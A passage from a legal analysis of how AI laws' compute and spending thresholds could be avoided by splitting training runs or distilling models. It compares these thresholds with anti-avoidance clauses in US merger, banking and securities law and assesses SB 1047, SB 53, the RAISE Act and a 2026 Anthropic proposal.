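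Even then, the laboratory would have gained some time, because a designation is not retroactive. The Commission could argue that the duties began earlier because the laboratory should have notified it of a model with high-impact capabilities, but its own guidelines weaken that argument. Until the Commission revises those guidelines or adopts further indicators, a laboratory could probably sell an efficient frontier model for some months without the heavier duties, and might replace the model before the Commission designated it.

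## Clauses that write the purpose of a threshold into its text

Article 51 can cover a model below its compute threshold because EU legislators wrote the reason for the threshold, high-impact capabilities, into the article. American legislators and agencies have more often kept a purely numerical threshold and added an anti-avoidance clause, which disregards or penalizes arrangements that people make to stay below it. Under such a clause, a judge who looks past the form of an arrangement is following the text. Disputes are then about what has to be proved, and four older clauses each require something different.

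### Mergers split or delayed to avoid notice

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act makes companies notify the American antitrust agencies before large mergers. Under the Federal Trade Commission's *§ 801.90* (2010), the agencies disregard any device used "for the purpose of avoiding" that duty and apply the act to "the substance of the transaction".

One of the rule's examples is the sale of twenty hardware stores, each a separate company, when sales above $50 million require notice. The buyer and seller sign five $12 million contracts that take effect on five successive days. The rule treats the contracts as a single $60 million sale, which is above the limit. A similar clause in SB 53 would let a court treat sister companies X and Y as having done a single training run, if someone could prove why the group divided it.

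After setting aside an avoidance device, the agencies must still apply the ordinary thresholds to what really happened. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) explains that companies may price a deal just below the limit expressly to avoid notice, because they really have bought less. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 operations on its lawyers' advice would be safe even under a clause of this kind.

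A legitimate business reason does not always protect the parties. In March 2016, Toshiba needed the money from selling its medical-equipment company before its financial year ended on March 31, which left no time for clearance. Canon paid $6.1 billion for one nonvoting share and options on nearly all the voting stock, while a special-purpose company bought the existing voting shares for a nominal price. Canon exercised the options in December, after clearance. The agencies argued that Canon had already bought the company in March, because from then on it would gain or lose as the company's value changed. Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million to settle.

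Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff later explained that they ask whether the benefit that motivated a structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba's wish for quick money may have been legitimate, but it could get the money quickly only by delaying the filing. A tax saving unrelated to the filing would have been acceptable. The FTC also treats a device that delays notice like one that eliminates it.

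On this test, a group would be safe if it split a training run because X had always done its research, but not if it split the run to release a model before its safety framework was ready, however urgently it needed the sales.

The clause makes the law less certain. HSF Kramer thinks the staff's question is too simple and would also look for subterfuge and a lack of economic substance. The companies settled all the enforcement actions it describes, so courts didn't have to choose between the two approaches in those cases. Lawyers had been able to rely since 2003 on advice that special dividends could never be avoidance devices, until the FTC's *Seeing the Whole Picture on Avoidance Devices* (2020) withdrew it. A special dividend is a one-off payment to shareholders, which can lower a company's price before a sale.

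The clause cannot reach a deal whose substance does not require notice, as a dispute about AI chips shows. In December 2025, Nvidia paid $20 billion for a nonexclusive license to the technology of the chip designer Groq and hired Groq's chief executive and core engineers. Neither a nonexclusive license nor hiring requires notice. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suggested that the companies had chosen this structure to avoid review. HSF Kramer answers that Groq stayed in business and could license its technology to others, so the deal was in substance a license and some hiring. That reading of the rule seems right, unless the license was exclusive in practice. If such deals ought to be reviewed, the problem is the definition of what needs notice.

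### Cash payments kept below $10,000

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. A federal statute makes it illegal to "structure" a transaction, usually by breaking it into smaller ones, for the purpose of evading that report. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler who had lost $160,000 at a Reno casino returned with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino would have to report it. He then went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks, each for less than $10,000.

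Waldemar Ratzlaf admitted that he wanted to avoid the reports. But the criminal penalty then applied only to people who violated the ban "willfully", and the Court held, five to four, that the government had to prove he knew that structuring was illegal. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought people might split cash for reasons that were not obviously wicked. For example, a shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce her risk of a tax audit. Justice Harry Blackmun, in dissent, thought it was enough that a person knew of the bank's duty to report and set out to defeat it.

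Eight months later, in September 1994, Congress sided with Blackmun. It added a penalty subsection that applies to "whoever violates this section" and omits the word "willfully", according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. Williams, in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes*, describes this as Congress's response to *Ratzlaf*. Prosecutors must still prove that the defendant knew about the bank's reporting duty and acted to evade it, but not knowing that structuring is a crime is no longer a defense.

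This makes the ban easier to enforce and harsher. Ginsburg's shopkeeper now risks up to five years in prison even if she earned the money honestly. A state that copied the ban for training compute would have to decide whether an engineer who split a run between two subsidiaries after reading about the 10^26 threshold should face the same risk. A civil penalty would fit better with the rest of these laws.

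### Shareholders who do not appear on the register

A company with more than $10 million in assets must register its shares and publish regular reports once 2,000 people hold the shares "of record", or 500 people who are not accredited investors (a category mostly for the wealthy). Only names on the company's register count, so a broker holding shares for a thousand clients is one holder. *Legal Guardrails for a Unicorn Crackdown* argues that the limit therefore has "no real constraining effect".

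The eCFR's *Definition of securities “held of record”* gives the anti-avoidance clause in paragraph (b)(3) of the rule. If the company "knows or has reason to know" that the form of holding is "used primarily to circumvent" the registration duty, the beneficial owners count as holders.

"Has reason to know" lowers the burden of proof, because nobody has to find a message in which the company admits what it knew. In a clause about compute, the phrase would stop a subsidiary from arguing that only its parent knew why the run was split. "Primarily" raises the burden, because an arrangement is allowed if avoidance was only a secondary reason for it. Most brokers hold shares for clients because that makes trading easier, so the clause does not cover them.

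In 2011, Goldman Sachs planned to let its clients invest in Facebook through a single vehicle, and commentators asked whether that vehicle should count as one holder. The next year, Congress raised the main limit from 500 to 2,000 holders and told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to consider whether it needed better tools to enforce paragraph (b)(3). SEC staff reviewed the clause's history and concluded that the existing tools were adequate. The clause has done little to change how companies count their holders, and it is probably a poor model for a firm limit on divided training runs.

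### Swaps that hid a stake in a railroad

The fourth clause, Rule 13d-3(b), concerns investors who must disclose that they own more than 5% of a company's shares. An investor is a "beneficial owner" if it has the power to vote or sell the shares. Under the clause, an investor also counts as a beneficial owner if it uses an arrangement to avoid beneficial ownership "as part of a plan or scheme to evade" the disclosure rules.

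The Children's Investment Fund (TCI), a hedge fund, wanted to change how the railroad company CSX was run. It bought some shares and entered into swaps, contracts under which banks paid it the gains on CSX shares and it paid them interest and any losses. The swaps gave TCI no shares, but it knew the banks would usually buy matching shares to protect themselves. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Staff Advises That 13D Disclosure Requirements Do Not Extend to Total Return Equity Swaps* (2008), TCI spread the swaps among eight banks and gained exposure to more than 14% of the company. This kept each bank below 5%, so none would have to disclose its shares either.

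In *CSX Corp. v. Children's Inv. Fund Management (UK)* (2008), Judge Lewis Kaplan of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York began by criticizing people who defend themselves with "formalistic arguments" after defeating a law's purpose. But he did not need to rely on that purpose alone, because the rule had a clause covering plans to evade disclosure. He found that TCI had used the swaps as part of such a plan, so the clause made it the owner of the shares the banks held. He did not decide whether TCI had any real power over those shares. He reasoned that the clause would add nothing to the definition of ownership if it covered only people who were already owners.

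A week earlier, staff at the SEC, which wrote the clause, had sent the judge a letter supporting TCI. According to Ropes & Gray's *CSX Decision Results in Beneficial Ownership but No Meaningful Relief* (2008), they thought the clause required an intent to create a false appearance, not just a wish to avoid disclosure. The judge, who was the first to rule on these swaps, disagreed with that reading.

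On appeal, the three judges in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *CSX Corp. v. The Children’s Inv. Fund Mgmt* (2011) could not agree on when a swap makes someone an owner, so they decided other points. McDermott's *Second Circuit Issues Opinion in CSX v. TCI* described the question as still "in flux". CSX gained little from winning at trial, because both courts let the funds vote their shares.

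The case also helps interpret New York's phrase "group of persons acting in concert". Securities law treats investors who act together as one person, and Kaplan found that TCI and another fund, 3G, had formed a group at least ten months before they disclosed one. Without a written agreement to rely on, he pointed to 3G's share purchases right after meetings with TCI and to an internal message that read, "we cannot be in a group so we are careful on sending [financial] models". The appeals court wanted more detailed findings before it would uphold this conclusion. An attorney general could more easily show that X and Y acted in concert, because they share a parent and trained the same model.

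| Clause | What someone has to prove about intent | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Merger notice, 801.90 | A purpose of avoiding or delaying notice | The agencies apply the thresholds to the real transaction |
| Cash reports, 5324 | Knowledge of the bank's duty and a purpose of evading it | A fine or up to five years in prison |
| Record holders, 12g5-1(b)(3) | The company knew, or had reason to know, that the form of holding was mainly a way around the law | The owners behind the register count |
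| Share ownership, 13d-3(b) | A plan or scheme to evade disclosure, and possibly a false appearance | The investor counts as an owner and must disclose |

### SB 1047's test of similar performance

California's legislators tried a different approach in SB 1047. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. This second test did not depend on intent, so a developer that stayed below the threshold by using a better training method would have had the same duties as one that stayed below it to avoid the law.

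Because the comparison was fixed to 2024, the amount of compute that brought a model under the law would have fallen every year. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, the rate Reason Foundation cites, a developer in 2028 would need only about 1.25 × 10^25 operations to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26. Critics objected that the bill would gradually cover models far behind the frontier. That criticism was fair if the aim was to regulate the leading companies, but the broader coverage was deliberate and sensible if the aim was to regulate models able to do a certain amount of harm, since a dangerous ability remains dangerous when more companies have it.

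The test would also have been hard to apply before training, because developers would have had to forecast benchmark scores, and those using unusual methods would have forecast them least accurately. Supporters could reply that the bill required only a reasonable expectation, and that large developers already predict a model's performance before paying to train it.

Legislators dropped the test in June 2024 and instead required that a model cost more than $100 million to train, in addition to using more than 10^26 operations. A cost test works in the opposite direction over time. If the price of computing halves, a run that used to cost $100 million costs $50 million, and the law covers fewer models of the same size.

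SB 1047 also had a true anti-avoidance clause, in its section on penalties. A court would have disregarded the separate legal existence of affiliated companies if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability, and if that structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages. The clause covered who would pay after a violation and did not provide for adding up the companies' training compute.

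### The original RAISE Act

New York's first version of the RAISE Act defined frontier models by cost and distillation as well as compute. A model qualified if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. A model distilled from such a model also qualified if the distillation's compute cost exceeded $5 million, regardless of the number of operations. The heavier duties applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the March 2026 amendments removed the minimum cost and the coverage of distilled models and adopted California's language instead.

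The distillation test would have covered a company that trained a large teacher model in secret and sold only the student model. It would have had much less effect on a company that distilled someone else's model. If that company spent $20 million on the student and nothing else, it would have trained a frontier model but remained far below the $100 million needed for the heavier duties.

The act also left some doubt about what counted as distillation. It defined the term as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Much of the text on the internet now comes from large models, so a developer could train on their output without knowing it. A court could have used the requirement of similar capabilities to exclude such cases, but the developer would still have had to guess how similar the models could be before the definition applied.

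### The proposals of 2026

Two newer proposals use spending thresholds to cover companies with little revenue, such as a laboratory with billions from investors but only $20 million in revenue. One of them, a New York bill called RAISE Act 2.0, would extend the law to any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, according to PYMNTS. It would also require yearly outside audits and apply the maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million daily, so a repeated violation could cost $90 million in a month.

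Anthropic published a framework in June 2026 and has since shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework would cover a developer of very large models if it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so a federal definition could make some disputes over the state thresholds irrelevant.

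The two spending tests cover different periods. A laboratory that spends $400 million a year reaches New York's figure in three years but never reaches Anthropic's. New York's three-year period also makes it harder for a laboratory to stay under the threshold by moving a large payment from December to January.

Both tests replace a dispute about revenue with one about spending. Someone has to decide whether the cost of failed experiments counts as money spent on a developer's models, and whether the salary of an engineer who makes a chatbot faster counts as research spending. Anthropic's use of AI revenue as a measure exempts a supermarket chain that trains one large model, but someone must again decide how much of a search engine's advertising income comes from AI. These problems seem manageable for a regulator with power to write accounting rules, but they would be harder to handle under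 a statute that left everything to the attorney general.

#### David Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to the draft federal bill in October 2026. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 operations is still the frontier. He accepted that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for companies truly at the frontier but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

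Sacks has a good point about the compute threshold alone. If a run of 10^26 operations cost about $100 million in early 2025, as Pistillo and Villalobos estimated, one of 10^25 cost about $10 million, which many start-ups can raise. But the framework would cover a start-up that trained such a model only if it also met one of the financial tests. Sacks is right if the draft drops those tests, but if it keeps them, a company with $30 million in revenue and a $50 million research budget would be outside the law however many operations it used.

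A young company with few customers that spends $1.5 billion a year on research is a harder case for both sides. Sacks could fairly call it a start-up, and Anthropic's framework would cover it. Covering it seems reasonable, because the company can afford to comply.

The Center for Data Innovation criticizes fixed compute thresholds more broadly, including those in the three states and in the Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft that would copy California's figure. It cites Epoch AI's projection that over 200 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030. A threshold meant for a handful of systems would then impose audits and reports on many ordinary ones, while distilled and reasoning models with the same abilities would escape it. The center wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update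 it regularly.

Such a definition would fit the purpose of these laws better than any compute threshold, but developers often wouldn't know whether it covered them until they had trained and tested a model. It would also move the most contested decision from legislators to an agency. Congress could reduce the first problem by keeping a compute threshold for the duties that apply during training and using tested capabilities for the rest.

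### How the designs treat the three test cases

The table applies each design to three cases. The first is the laboratory with little revenue that trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The second is a company with $2 billion in AI revenue that keeps a teacher model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations to itself and sells a student model trained with 2 × 10^25. The third is the pair of sister companies that each contribute 6 × 10^25 operations to one model. The last two rows are hypothetical amendments to SB 53. All the answers are inferences, and those for the 2026 proposals assume the terms that PYMNTS, Baker Botts and 24/7 Wall St. report.

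| Design | Does the laboratory have the heavier duties? | Does the law cover the student model? | Does the law cover the sister companies' model and its developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted | No | No | Arguable |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Yes | Yes, if it should match a 2024 model at 10^26 | Yes |
| Original RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| RAISE Act 2.0 | Only if it has spent over $1 billion in three years | Probably not | Probably |
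| Anthropic's proposal | Only if it spends over $1 billion a year on research | Yes | Yes, if the group passes a financial test |
| SB 53 with a clause like 801.90 | No | Probably not | Yes, if the group split the run to avoid the law |
| SB 53 with affiliates' compute added together | No | No | Yes |

The clause modeled on 801.90 does not cover the laboratory, which has arranged nothing to avoid the threshold and has little revenue because it has few customers. The clause probably does not cover the student model either, since a student is cheaper to run and the company would want one anyway. Only the sister companies have a form that differs from their substance.

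Legislators worried about sister companies could address them without a test of intent. SB 53 already adds affiliates' revenue together, and repeating "together with its affiliates" in the definition of a frontier developer would do the same for compute. X and Y would know before training began whether the law covered them, and no court would have to search their messages for a motive. This amendment would not cover two unrelated companies that agreed to split a training run, whereas New York's wording about acting in concert would.

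Anthropic's proposal covers the two sister models almost by accident. Each uses more than 10^25 operations, so dividing the run in two does not take either below the threshold. Combining a low compute threshold with a high financial one leaves much less to gain from splitting or distilling, although a group might then try to divide its revenue or research budget.

### When legislators have dropped or rejected a clause

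The first RAISE Act covered distilled models, and legislators removed those words in the March 2026 amendments. A developer in New York can therefore argue that a court should not put them back. This is about as strong as an argument from drafting history can be, because the legislature had passed the provision that it later deleted.

The attorney general's best answer is that legislators replaced the whole definition to match California's and may never have taken a view on distillation separately. Governor Hochul described the result as a unified benchmark, which supports that reading. This argument would not restore the $5 million test, but it would help if the developer cited the deletion to exclude computing that California's wording includes, such as the operations used to generate a student model's training data with a teacher model.

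The inference from SB 1047 is weaker. SB 53 has no test of similar performance and no clause about affiliates that use their corporate structure to avoid liability, and a developer could argue that California considered both and rejected them. But legislators removed the performance test from SB 1047, a different bill, a year earlier, and the affiliate clause was still in that bill when Governor Newsom vetoed it. On smaller models, he objected that the bill might cover too little, so his veto is poor evidence that California wanted to protect companies that split a training run.

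*Ratzlaf* supports caution about bills that never became law. Blackmun relied on a House committee's 1991 report on an unenacted version of a money-laundering bill, and Ginsburg answered that such a report was not "a secure indicator of congressional intent at any time". A court should treat RAISE Act 2.0 with the same caution. The words "gross revenues" in the current law already show that it does not reach rich laboratories with little revenue, so a developer does not need to argue that nobody would propose a $1 billion spending test if it did.

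Developers can also argue that because legislators have written anti-avoidance clauses into other laws, leaving one out suggests that people may arrange their affairs as they like. Ginsburg's opinion cites a good precedent for this, an 1873 Supreme Court case about a two-cent tax on checks of $20 or more. The Court explained that a careful person could pay a $20 debt with two $10 checks and owe no tax, because nothing in the law forbade it.

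However, legislators sometimes write an anti-avoidance clause to confirm what courts would do anyway. The history of the structuring ban supports both views of such clauses, as confirming existing law and as changing it. According to a Senate report that Ginsburg discusses, Congress meant part of the statute to codify an appeals court decision against a man who had bought about twenty-one cashier's checks, some under false names, but the report also described structuring itself as a new offense. A judge who found no anti-avoidance clause in SB 53 would therefore have to ask what the law was without one. For X and Y, that depends on who "used" the computing power, and the judge could infer little about that from the missing clause.
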